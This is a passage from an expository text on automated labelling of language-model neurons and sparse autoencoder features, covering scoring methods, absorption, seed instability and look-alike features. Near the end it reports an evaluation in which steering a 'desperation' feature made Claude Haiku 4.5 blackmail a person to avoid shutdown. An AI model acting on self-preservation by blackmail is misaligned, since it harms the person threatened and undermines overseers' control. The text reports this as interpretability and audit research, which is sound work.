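A label scores 1 if the simulated activations work as well as the real ones, and 0 if they work no better than a constant. This score takes a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used the correlation between simulated and real activations, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people preferred the higher-scoring labels, in case the labels were a code that only GPT-4 could use.

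OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and most of the high-scoring neurons were not very interesting. Labels were worse in later layers and in larger models. In layer 10, the average score on a mix of strongly activating and random passages was 0.147. The researchers raised this to 0.718 by labeling directions instead of neurons and adjusting each direction so that its activations better matched a label. The layer therefore contains directions that are easy to label, but the search selected them for that reason and not because GPT-2 XL uses them.

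### From simulation to detection and agents

Simulation requires predicting a number for every token, so researchers now often use tests that take less compute and have yes-or-no answers. In *detection* scoring, a language model is given a label and a passage and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In a variant called *fuzzing*, some tokens in the passage are highlighted, and the model predicts whether the feature is active on those tokens.

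These tests treat the label as a classifier, which can go wrong in two ways:

precision = share of the text fitting the label that activates the feature

recall = share of the text activating the feature that fits the label

The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" has perfect recall but low precision, because it also covers "bus stop". The label "'stop' after 'don't'" has perfect precision but lower recall, because it leaves out "won't stop".

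Tests can easily miss low precision. If the inactive passages are a random sample, few of them will contain "stop", so a judge using the broader label will rarely make a mistake. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) makes the stronger claim that most evaluations use only the inputs that activate a neuron most, and so measure only recall.

One remedy is to look for counterexamples. OpenAI found that scores rose when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and then revised its label to fit the neuron's activations on them. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, later methods built on this idea with counterexample-guided revision in 2025 and agentic testing in 2026, in which an agent proposes a label, tests it against the feature's activations, and revises it over several rounds.

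MAIA, an early agent of this kind for vision models, could generate and edit images and measure how a neuron's activation changed. Atkinson and Feucht report a test of MAIA on artificial neurons whose correct labels the researchers knew. Human judges clearly preferred MAIA's labels to those of an earlier one-step method, and slightly preferred them to labels written by people. This is encouraging, but real neurons may not have a correct label.

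An agent studying feature 2117 could write both the cricket report and the American's essay about tea, then check whether the feature activates on each. This is much better than relying on whatever the cookery blogs happen to contain, and is close to how a linguist tests sentences on a living speaker. Someone or something still has to think of "British writer" as an alternative to "tea".

### One neuron, several apparent meanings

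"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" (2021) showed that interpreting a neuron from a single dataset can be misleading. A neuron's most activating sentences could suggest one simple concept in one dataset and a different concept in another, when the neuron actually encoded something far more complex. The same was true of directions that combined several neurons. The paper attributed this illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to common text datasets covering only narrow slices of possible English sentences.

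Geometry could produce such an illusion because sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar activations. The sentences furthest along a direction are therefore likely to include groups of similar sentences, which have something in common whether or not the direction represents it. In another dataset, different sentences lie furthest along the same direction, and they have something else in common.

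A broader sample would at least have led the researcher to a better label for feature 2117. But a BERT neuron may have no short label that fits all its activations, so each new dataset could suggest another plausible but wrong one. The researchers advised testing a label on more than one dataset.

### Testing the best labels for GPT-2 XL

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) counted roughly 1,700 labels with scores of at least 0.8 and tested 300 of them in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and write a sentence around each. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether that text fitted the label. They removed ambiguous cases.

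The average precision was 0.64, meaning that about a third of the text that fitted a label did not activate the neuron. The average recall was 0.50, meaning that half of the text that activated the neuron did not fit the label. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" did not activate on a sentence about Thursday but did activate on one about Philadelphia. The labels were still far better than chance, scoring 0.56 on a measure that combines precision and recall, while labels paired with random neurons scored zero.

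It may seem odd that a label with a score above 0.8 can be wrong so often. Huang and colleagues explain this with a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". GPT-4's score came from ten passages, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. The label's mistake can only show up if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of this is

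1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

So the label will almost certainly get a perfect score. But when Huang and colleagues generate test sentences from the label, about half of them contain "2001", and precision is 0.5.

The researchers also tested whether the labels pick out neurons that affect GPT-2 XL's answers. One task was to complete sentences like "The capital of Canada is". They took the neurons whose labels concerned locations, replaced their activations with those from a prompt about another country, and checked whether the answer changed to match that country. They did the same for numbers, verbs and expressions of time.

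Neurons chosen by label had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, except those for numbers, which had somewhat more. Neurons chosen because their activations closely tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked the words most closely accounted for 80% of the effect. GPT-2 XL therefore uses its neurons for these concepts, but the labels did little to identify which ones. Huang and colleagues found no task where changing a single neuron changed the answer, so the neuron is probably too small a unit.

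Some labels are also too vague to test properly. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contain the phrase "related to". The label "mentions of pizza and related food items" may or may not include pasta, and it isn't clear whether a question mark should activate a neuron labeled "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods".

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) checked the labels of 200 random sparse autoencoder features by hand and found that few of the labels were good, although such features should be easier to label than neurons. The features came from one layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, and the labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers look up features.

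| Result of the check | Features |
|---|---|
| No coherent pattern in the activating examples | 155 |
| Coherent pattern, inaccurate label | 22 |
| Coherent pattern, accurate label | 23 |

Only 11.5% of the features had both a clear pattern and an accurate label. In most of the failures, the examples had no clear pattern for the labeller to describe. The figure may not be typical, because it comes from a preliminary check of a single autoencoder by Meng and colleagues, who were developing an alternative to such labels.

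### Random networks and random dictionaries

Random networks can serve as a control for these scores, as they did for the probes on Othello-GPT. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared trained Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on both kinds of network, took 100 features from each autoencoder, and had a Llama model write the labels and judge them by fuzzing.

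Features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained networks in many settings, including with the largest model. As a control, the researchers gave a trained network a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that a token such as "papers" never had the same embedding twice. Scores then fell almost to chance.

The control suggests that an autoencoder can find a feature active only on "papers" in an ordinary random network because the word has the same embedding each time. Later layers scramble that vector without erasing the difference between "papers" and other words. Given a list of passages that all contain the word, the labelling model accurately describes when the feature is active.

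The labels can also describe distinctions that a random network doesn't make. One feature was active on the word "trainers", and the first part of its label was "nouns denoting people who train others", but one of the feature's three top examples was an advertisement for Asics running shoes.

Heap and colleagues found a simple measure that does separate the two kinds of network. It is the entropy of a feature's activation across different tokens:

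H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i. A feature that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained networks entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In the random networks it stayed low. Only the trained networks had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their labels well.

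This result means that a high average score isn't enough to conclude that a network has learned the concepts in the labels. It doesn't show that features in trained networks are meaningless, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that it does. The gap in scores between trained and random networks was also clearer in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

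Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder rather than the language model. They trained autoencoders on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and used GPT-4o-mini to label 200 features from each. The judge then used each label to predict which of 100 passages activated the feature. Half of them did, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. An ordinary autoencoder scored 0.90. One whose directions had to stay close to random starting points scored 0.88 and matched the ordinary one on a test of editing facts in the model.

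"Close" here means that the researchers required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A direction can meet this limit and still have a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to the starting point. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the limit leaves a lot of room to learn. The autoencoder could also learn which inputs should activate each feature. The near-tie therefore shows that label scores hardly change when the directions change a lot, which is a weaker conclusion than that random features are as interpretable as learned ones.

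In another, stricter test, they fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature at random values and trained only the thresholds and the directions. Scores were much lower, but about 30% of the features still scored above 0.7. We would expect this from the BERT study, since even an arbitrary direction can have activating examples with something in common.

### One label for a hundred features

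All these tests check whether a label fits its feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, asks how many other features the label fits. McCann examined 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand for an earlier project, taken from Gemma 2 2B and the smallest Pythia model. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared their label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", belonged to 101 features.

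We can measure how much a label narrows things down by counting bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities, so picking one feature out of N takes log₂ N bits. For an autoencoder with a million features, that is

log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20 bits

Identifying one feature among a million takes about 20 bits of information. Suppose a feature's label is "tea", and "tea" correctly describes 1,000 of the million features. The label provides only about 10 of the 20 bits, because choosing among the 1,000 takes another log₂ 1,000, or about 10. Even a label that fits just ten features leaves more than 3 bits missing.

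To get an average for a whole set of labels, McCann uses

information in the labels = log₂ N − Σ (nₖ/N) log₂ nₖ

where nₖ is the number of features with label k. For the 722 features, the total needed is 9.50 bits and the labels supply 6.65. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features.

These numbers probably don't apply to features in general. The collection includes many grammatical features, with labels like "plural subjects" and "promotes singular verbs", so its features resemble one another more than those in a random sample would. Many features with the same label are also in different layers, so adding the layer to the label would distinguish them. Some may represent the same concept at successive stages of processing, in which case the shared label is informative. McCann expects machine-written labels to be duplicated even more often but has not measured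 this.

Detection scoring doesn't reveal that a label is too broad, however many passages it uses. Suppose feature 2117 is active on instructions for making tea, feature 2118 is active on reviews of tea shops, and both are labeled "tea". To score each feature, the judge uses the label to tell passages that activate the feature from random passages. It gets nearly all of them right for both features, so each scores perhaps 0.95. The test for 2117 would show what the label leaves out only if it also included passages that activate 2118 instead, and vice versa, but random passages include these only by accident.

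McCann proposes *discrimination scoring*, which uses those passages. For each feature, researchers find its closest neighbours, the features active on most of the same text. They then collect pairs of passages, one that activates only the feature and one that activates only a neighbour. The judge picks the passage that better fits the feature's label. With the label "tea", the judge can only guess between a recipe and a shop review, so the score is about 0.5. With "instructions for making tea", it should be close to 1.

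With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, this takes about 32 times as much computation as a single detection score. McCann has not yet tried it on real labels. Dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that share it would take less computation, and would lower the score of "plural nouns" from 0.95 to below 0.01. But that penalty would be easy to avoid, since "nouns in the plural" would count as a new label. Rewording a label would not improve its discrimination score, because it would not help the judge choose between the passages.

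### Whether enough text settles a label

Decipherers of ancient scripts need a large corpus. Interpretability researchers seem much better placed than Ventris was in this respect, because they can run a model on as much text as they like. For GPT-2 XL, however, researchers ran the model on 50,000 passages but used only 20 per neuron to produce the label and ten to score it.

More text helps only if it includes passages that distinguish between rival labels. Suppose one passage in a thousand distinguishes "tea" from "British writer". A random sample of ten passages will then contain no such passage 99% of the time, and reducing that risk to 5% takes about 3,000 passages. If all the passages come from British cookery blogs, no sample will be large enough. A researcher who thinks of the rival label can write a single passage that separates the two, so varied text and good guesses about rival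 labels matter more than the amount of text.

Shannon's calculation of how much text a codebreaker needs does not apply to labels, because a wrong label can fit any number of passages of the same kind, while decoding with a wrong key soon produces nonsense. Nobody has a list of possible labels to count, as a codebreaker can count possible keys, and OpenAI points out that some neurons may represent concepts that people have no words for.

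Autoencoders can also miss rare features. Korznikov and colleagues tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. The most common feature was active on about one input in 16, and the rarest on about one in 300,000. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones, even though the reconstructions accounted for 71% of the variance. Artificial data can be generated without limit, but more of it might not have helped, because reconstructing a rare feature does little to reduce an autoencoder's average error.

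The assumption that distribution reveals meaning holds up better, at least for sorting. GPT-4's labels, which are based on distribution alone, were much more accurate than labels paired with random neurons. But scholars of Linear B could not tell "boy" from "girl" by distribution, and researchers relying on it have ended up with 101 features for plural nouns.

The random networks suggest a more serious limit, which is that a feature can have a regular distribution even when the network hasn't learned to use it. A feature that is active on "papers" has a perfectly regular distribution in such a network, but only because of the text and the fixed embedding. Linguists can infer a sign's meaning from its distribution because they assume that people wrote it to be understood. For a feature, researchers need separate evidence that the rest of the network uses it. Some look for this evidence by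 labeling a feature from its weights or its effects on the output instead of its activating examples.

### Labels as hypotheses

Defenders of automatic labelling can accept most of these results. Lamsiyah and colleagues, like Sharkey and colleagues, treat a label as a hypothesis, and they rank the evidence for it. A label has weak support if it rests only on selected activating examples, and moderate support if it predicts the feature's activations on unseen passages, including ones where the feature is inactive. Strong support requires testing the label on difficult counterexamples and checking whether it distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

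In 2023, OpenAI warned that even its high-scoring labels were "simply describing a correlation" and might fail on unfamiliar text. Ventris's guess that some Linear B words were Cretan place names had little support at first, but it was valuable because it led to readings he could check. Automatic labels can be useful in the same way. Nobody could read the activating examples of a million features, but a researcher can use rough labels to choose which fifty to examine.

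This is a good defence of making labels with little effort, but not of using them without testing them. If someone reports that a model uses a "plural nouns" feature to choose a verb, McCann suggests reading this as a claim about one of the many features with that label. It would also help to list the labellers' doubts alongside the labels. The researchers who labelled the 722 features added notes to 70 of them, and more than half of those notes contain qualifications such as "mostly", "sometimes" or "except".

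## The Golden Gate Bridge feature and the search for basic units

"Golden Gate Bridge" is probably the best-known label for a feature, and it has better evidence behind it than most. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found the feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It is less clear that the feature is a basic unit of the model, because researchers who train a second autoencoder on the same model, with a different size or random starting point, get a partly different list of features.

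### Testing the feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

At the time, researchers had mostly tried sparse autoencoders on small models, and nobody knew whether they would work on a commercial model. Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The autoencoders' lists of directions, called *dictionaries*, had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The bridge feature is in the largest dictionary.

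To test whether the feature is active only when the bridge is relevant, researchers had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 of its activations on a scale from 0 (no connection to the bridge) to 3 (text that the label clearly describes). The strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge. Weaker ones included references to other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges.

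Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure how often the feature fails to activate on text about the bridge. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. The bridge feature was more active, on average, than any other feature in every language they tested. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. A narrower label, such as "the English words 'Golden Gate Bridge'", could not explain these results.

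Anthropic researchers then fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal activation, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. For 24 hours, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of the model with the feature strengthened. When asked how to spend $10, this version recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*.

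So both what activates the feature and what the feature does support the label. But *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the median passage that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge, according to Claude 3 Opus's ratings. Templeton and colleagues worry less about weak activations because strong ones affect the output most. That is a good reason to call the feature "Golden Gate Bridge" when steering with it, but a weaker reason to think it represents the bridge. The steering result is also weaker evidence of what the feature represents, because the model never reaches ten times the normal maximum on its own.

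### Why features split

The 1-million-feature dictionary has one feature for San Francisco, the 4-million-feature dictionary has two, and the 34-million-feature dictionary has eleven, each more specific. This is called *feature splitting*. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler example from Gemma 2 2B. One autoencoder trained on that model has no single feature for words that start with L, but has one for lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L".

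A small calculation shows why training favours this. Suppose the activation is (1, 0.3) for words with a lowercase "l" and (1, −0.3) for words with an uppercase "L". The first number encodes the letter and the second the case. Here are three possible dictionaries, with the total strength and the squared error for each word:

| Features in the dictionary | Total strength | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
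| "starts with L" | 1 | 0.09 |
| "starts with L", "lowercase", "uppercase" | 1.3 | 0 |
| "starts with lowercase l", "starts with uppercase L" | 1.04 | 0 |

A person might prefer the second dictionary, which keeps the letter separate from the case. The third is just as accurate and has a lower sparsity penalty, so an autoencoder with room for two features will usually learn it. Chanin and colleagues don't consider this kind of splitting a serious problem, because anyone interested in the letter L can use both features.

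### Absorption

Chanin and colleagues are more worried about a related effect, which they call *absorption*. In another Gemma autoencoder, feature 6510 is active on most words that start with "s", so "starts with S" seems a good label, but the feature is inactive on "short". Feature 1085, which is active on "short" and variants such as "SHORT", encodes the first letter instead.

The sparsity penalty again explains this. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for everything else about "short". Suppose s and t have length one and are at right angles, and the activation for "short" is s + t. With one feature for each direction, the total strength is 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature that points along s + t can reconstruct the activation with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the single feature has a lower penalty, so training leads to a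 "short" feature that replaces the general one on this word. The general feature still activates on "sand", where the "short" feature is inactive.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. An autoencoder recovered all four when they were independent. But when one feature was active only if another was, the autoencoder's unit for the more general feature failed to activate whenever the more specific one was present.

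They also checked that Gemma uses the absorbed information. When they asked the model for the first letter of "short", ablating feature 1085 harmed its answer far more than ablating any other feature. After they removed the part of feature 1085 that lay along the "starts with S" direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

Researchers found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that others had published. Absorption makes features unreliable for detecting behavior, because a "deception" feature might not activate on one kind of deception. It also weakens the cricket-report test of whether feature 2117 means "British writer". Even if that label is correct, the feature might not activate on the report because a "county cricket" feature has absorbed the information, and the researcher would wrongly reject the label.

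### Larger dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough dictionary would contain a model's true units. By their criteria, the list of units would have to be unique and complete, and no unit could be divisible into smaller ones. Their dictionaries for GPT-2 ranged from 768 to 98,304 features.

To test whether a smaller dictionary was complete, researchers copied features into it from a larger one. If this improved the reconstruction, the smaller dictionary had lacked the information in those features. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half its size, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstruction.

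A dictionary of 34 million features did not cover everything Claude 3 Sonnet knew. The model could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. A dictionary with N working features had an even chance of including a concept that made up roughly one in N words of text. By that rule, a dictionary would need about a billion working features to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion words.

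Leask and colleagues tested whether features are divisible by training a second autoencoder on the directions the first had learned. A feature for Albert Einstein split into pieces for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The pieces accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. Still, given only the labels of a feature's pieces, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

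Leask and colleagues explain such combined features with coloured shapes. A dictionary with one feature for each of three colours and three shapes has six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, so that only one is active for a blue square. The second representation is sparser, but "blue square" is no more basic than "blue" and "square".

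Dictionaries of different sizes do share some features. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compared two dictionaries, one twice the size of the other, for a transformer trained on molecules. The study found very close matches for over 80% of the smaller dictionary's features in the first layer and for 55 to 65% in deeper layers.

### The same data with another random seed

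An autoencoder's weights start as random numbers, which depend on an arbitrary setting called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared two autoencoders that differed only in their seed. They paired each feature with one from the other autoencoder and counted the pair as shared if both their directions and the weights that detect them had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. By this test, most features were not shared. When they trained nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the others.

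The unmatched features are not all noise. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. Its nearest counterpart in the other run was active on fragments of words.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that better training can make dictionaries consistent. They used autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero. On language model activations, the average similarity of paired features from different runs was 0.80. That average includes pairs too dissimilar to count as matches, such as those with a similarity of 0.6, so it does not mean that 80% of features recurred. Paulo and Belrose had found this type of autoencoder less consistent than those with a sparsity penalty, so the design alone does not ensure consistency.

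Song and colleagues also cite a theorem that gives conditions for a unique dictionary. Suppose every activation is an exact sum of at most k features, and no two such sums are equal. Then, with the right examples, any two dictionaries that reconstruct everything perfectly are the same apart from the order and scale of their features. For d features, the theorem uses this many examples:

n = k × (number of ways to choose k features from d)²

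For artificial data with d = 16 and k = 3, n is 3 × 560², or 940,800. Song and colleagues needed only 50,000 examples to recover the true features with an average similarity of 0.97, so fewer than n examples can be enough. But with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time, n exceeds 10³⁶⁰. Real activations also don't meet the other conditions, because nobody knows the true k and no autoencoder reconstructs the activations perfectly. The theorem shows that a unique dictionary is possible, but gives little reason to think that anyone has found one.

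Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. Most features recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. The unstable features were active less often, mostly on text such as punctuation and parts of words. Removing them damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones.

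| What changed | Model | Features that recur |
|---|---|---|
| Seed (Paulo and Belrose) | Llama 3 8B | 30% |
| Seed (Paulo and Belrose) | Pythia 160M | 42% |
| Seed (Gerasimov and colleagues) | GPT-2 | about 75% on average |
| Size, 1,536 against 768 (Leask and colleagues) | GPT-2 | 57% |

These figures are not directly comparable. The Llama dictionary was eight times as large as the GPT-2 dictionary in the third row, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agree less. Paulo and Belrose also required the detecting weights to match, while Gerasimov and colleagues compared only directions.

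Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from different runs lie in much the same region of activation space, even though they point in different directions within it. Different sets of directions can describe the same region, just as two maps of a city can have different grid lines and still locate every building. The region is therefore a property of the model, but the features' directions within it depend on the random seed used for the run.

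### Whether a network has a sign list

Decipherers can correct their list of signs. If two shapes appear interchangeably in the same words, they are probably variants of one sign. This worked for Linear B because the scribes had all learned the same signs and had to read one another's tablets.

The number of signs in Linear B was also evidence that it was a syllabary, but the number of features in a dictionary isn't similar evidence about a model, because researchers choose that number before training the dictionary. The dictionary with nine features, one for each coloured shape, resembles a syllabary, where one sign stands for a whole combination of sounds. The dictionary with six features, one for each colour and each shape, resembles an alphabet. Both kinds of system can record the same information. The scribes at Knossos did write in a syllabary, but the model's activation for a blue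 square is the same vector whichever dictionary a researcher uses to describe it.

Language models have a finite, exact list of tokens at the input and output. Some small networks also have known units inside, such as the squares of an Othello board. In the middle of a large model, the later layers are the nearest thing to a community of readers, because their fixed weights determine which differences between activations matter. Researchers can test those differences by substitution, as linguists do with minimal pairs. However, unlike a scribe, who has to write one sign or another, a later layer multiplies the whole vector by a matrix and need not divide it into units first. The sign-list condition therefore holds at a language model's input and output but has not been met in between, where researchers have at best a stable core of features.

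### Words and their roles

A sign list also says nothing about how signs combine. If a model represented a sentence by adding up one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested an old proposal for solving it, in which a network has one vector f for each word (the filler) and another vector r for each position (the role):

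representation = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other and arranging the results in a grid. Suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, we get:

| Sentence | Plain sum | First column of the grid | Second column |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | (4, 3) | (1, 2) | (3, 1) |
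| dogs chase cats | (4, 3) | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |

The subject is now in the first column and the object in the second. In a real network, the role vectors are less tidy and W mixes the numbers further, so nobody could see the columns just by looking at the numbers.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this equation to the representations of seven language models, then replaced the real vectors with its output. The models behaved almost as before. They could also edit one role at a time. When the researchers moved "clever" from the subject to the object in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

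The model appears to represent each pair, such as "cats as subject", by combining a vector for the word with a vector for the role, rather than having a separate feature for every pair. With 10,000 words and ten roles, separate features would take 100,000 directions, while the equation needs only 10,010 vectors. McCoy and colleagues also fitted the equation without any sentences that had "scientist" as the subject, and it still worked on such sentences, which it could not have done if each pair had its own arbitrary direction.

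This is evidence for smaller units than a standard autoencoder can express, since an autoencoder only adds features together and would have to list each pair separately. It does not show that these are the only possible units, because the researchers supplied the roles and acknowledge that other schemes can also bind words to positions. As with the colours on the Othello board, this description may work well without being the most natural one.

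### Several dictionaries, and other shapes of unit

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a list of what the model truly uses. Leask and colleagues similarly advise trying dictionaries of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. One San Francisco feature may be enough to detect questions about the city, but studying how a model gives directions there might require all eleven.

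This reply is convincing when researchers can check the result directly, as in steering. It is less convincing when someone explains an answer by citing an active feature, because another dictionary might not contain that feature. Song and colleagues add that researchers must redo their labels whenever the features change. A sensible precaution is to check whether a feature recurs across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from features that had recurred, and after brief further training it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. But Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that recurrence does not validate a feature's meaning, since a researcher can give the same feature the same wrong label twice.

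Other researchers want to change the units themselves. In a nested dictionary, a small first group of features has to reconstruct the activation as well as it can on its own, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on. If the first group has a feature for "starts with S" but none for "short", the "starts with S" feature has to be active on the word "short", which removes the incentive for absorption. Another design lets a specific feature be active only when its more general parent is. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) selects features one at a time, each to fit the part of the activation that the earlier ones left unexplained.

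These designs still use single directions, which are a poor fit for a ring of weekdays or a curve of character counts. An autoencoder can cover a curve with features at many points, so two runs with different seeds may place them differently without either being wrong. Some researchers therefore propose treating the whole curve, or the plane it lies in, as the unit. Differences between seeds would then matter less, but someone would have to decide which features belong together. The grouping was easy to check for weekdays because everyone knows their order.

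## Features that look alike and act differently

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two similar-looking features for the colour green. Both are most active on passages of computer code about green, and both directly promote words for green. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, both features were active on the same token, in similar middle layers. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other left the answer unchanged. The label "green" accurately describes how both features look, but it doesn't show which one the model was using.

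### Following a feature's connections

The two features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce what a model's MLP layers compute instead of rebuilding an activation. Each feature adds a direction to the residual stream, and later features respond to the directions they read from it. The dot product of the two directions measures how strongly one feature could affect another:

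virtual weight = (direction that feature i adds) · (direction that feature j reads)

A large virtual weight between two features hardly matters if they are rarely active together. Anthropic's TWERA measure therefore adjusts each virtual weight for how much the two features are active together on real text.

The feature that had no effect on the model's answer about grass connects to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that web pages use for colours. One of those predicts the next digits of a code, and another detects lines that set a colour, such as "success: #6dbe5b". The feature that affected the answer connects to features for naming colours in several languages, including one that makes the model output "green".

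If the first feature represents green as a hex code, suppressing it should change the model's answer when the prompt calls for that code. When Anthropic asked the model "What is the hex value of green?", its answer was 00FF00. Suppressing the feature changed the answer to 0000FF, the code for blue.

This test is important because the evidence from connections depends on the labels of the later features. Those labels rest partly on the features' own activating examples, the kind of evidence that had failed to separate the two green features. The curve detectors had a similar weakness, but they are only a few layers from the pixels. The result of the hex question doesn't depend on whether the later features were labelled correctly.

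### Choosing between look-alikes

Anthropic collected ten groups of three to five features. The features in a group looked similar, but only one of them changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when the researchers suppressed it. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked each group from most to least likely to be the one that mattered, with a score of

(rank of the correct feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

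The score is 0 if the correct feature comes first and 1 if it comes last, so random rankings would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Activating examples | 0.457 |
| Activating examples and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Activating examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of four, 0.457 would mean an average rank of about 2.4 for the correct feature, and 0.355 would mean about 2.1, compared with 2.5 for guessing. Activating examples were nearly useless here partly because Anthropic had chosen features that looked alike, so the result is weak evidence about features picked at random. The downstream features helped more than the promoted words did, but Opus was still wrong much of the time, and ten groups is a small sample.

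In one example, a model was asked the colour of a sapphire. Three features appeared to be about blue, but their connections suggested that one was about colours in general, one about red, green and blue as the components of a screen colour, and one about naming blue. Only suppressing the third changed the model's answer, from "blue" to "red".

The same problem arises when researchers audit a model for dangerous behaviour. In one evaluation, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises this as a test and refuses to blackmail anyone. Anthropic found several features related to desperation, again with similar activating examples and promoted words. Only one of them connected to features for acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for describing it. Strengthening that feature made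 the model blackmail the person, but strengthening any of the others had no effect.

An auditor who monitored every feature labelled "desperation" might therefore get many alerts about novels and news reports. However, the experiment shows only what the feature can do when someone strengthens it. Haiku normally refuses to blackmail anyone in this scenario, so there was no unprompted blackmail to attribute to the feature.

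### Edge detectors that served to measure curvature

Neuroscientists faced this problem decades earlier. In 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that neurons in a cat's visual cortex respond better to bars and edges at particular angles than to spots of light. Most researchers assumed the neurons' function was to detect the boundaries of objects, but Sejnowski and Lehky (1987), in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, questioned this because boundaries are rare in images, yet most neurons in the visual cortex prefer bars and edges. They added that the neurons also respond weakly to textures and gradual changes in brightness, and that these responses might carry useful information too.

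To explore another possible function, they trained a small network to work out the curvature of a surface from its shading. At any point on a surface, the curvature is greatest in one direction and least in the direction at right angles to it. On a tin can, for example, the curvature is greatest around the can and zero along its length. These two values partly describe an object's shape, and they don't depend on the coordinates used for the surface.

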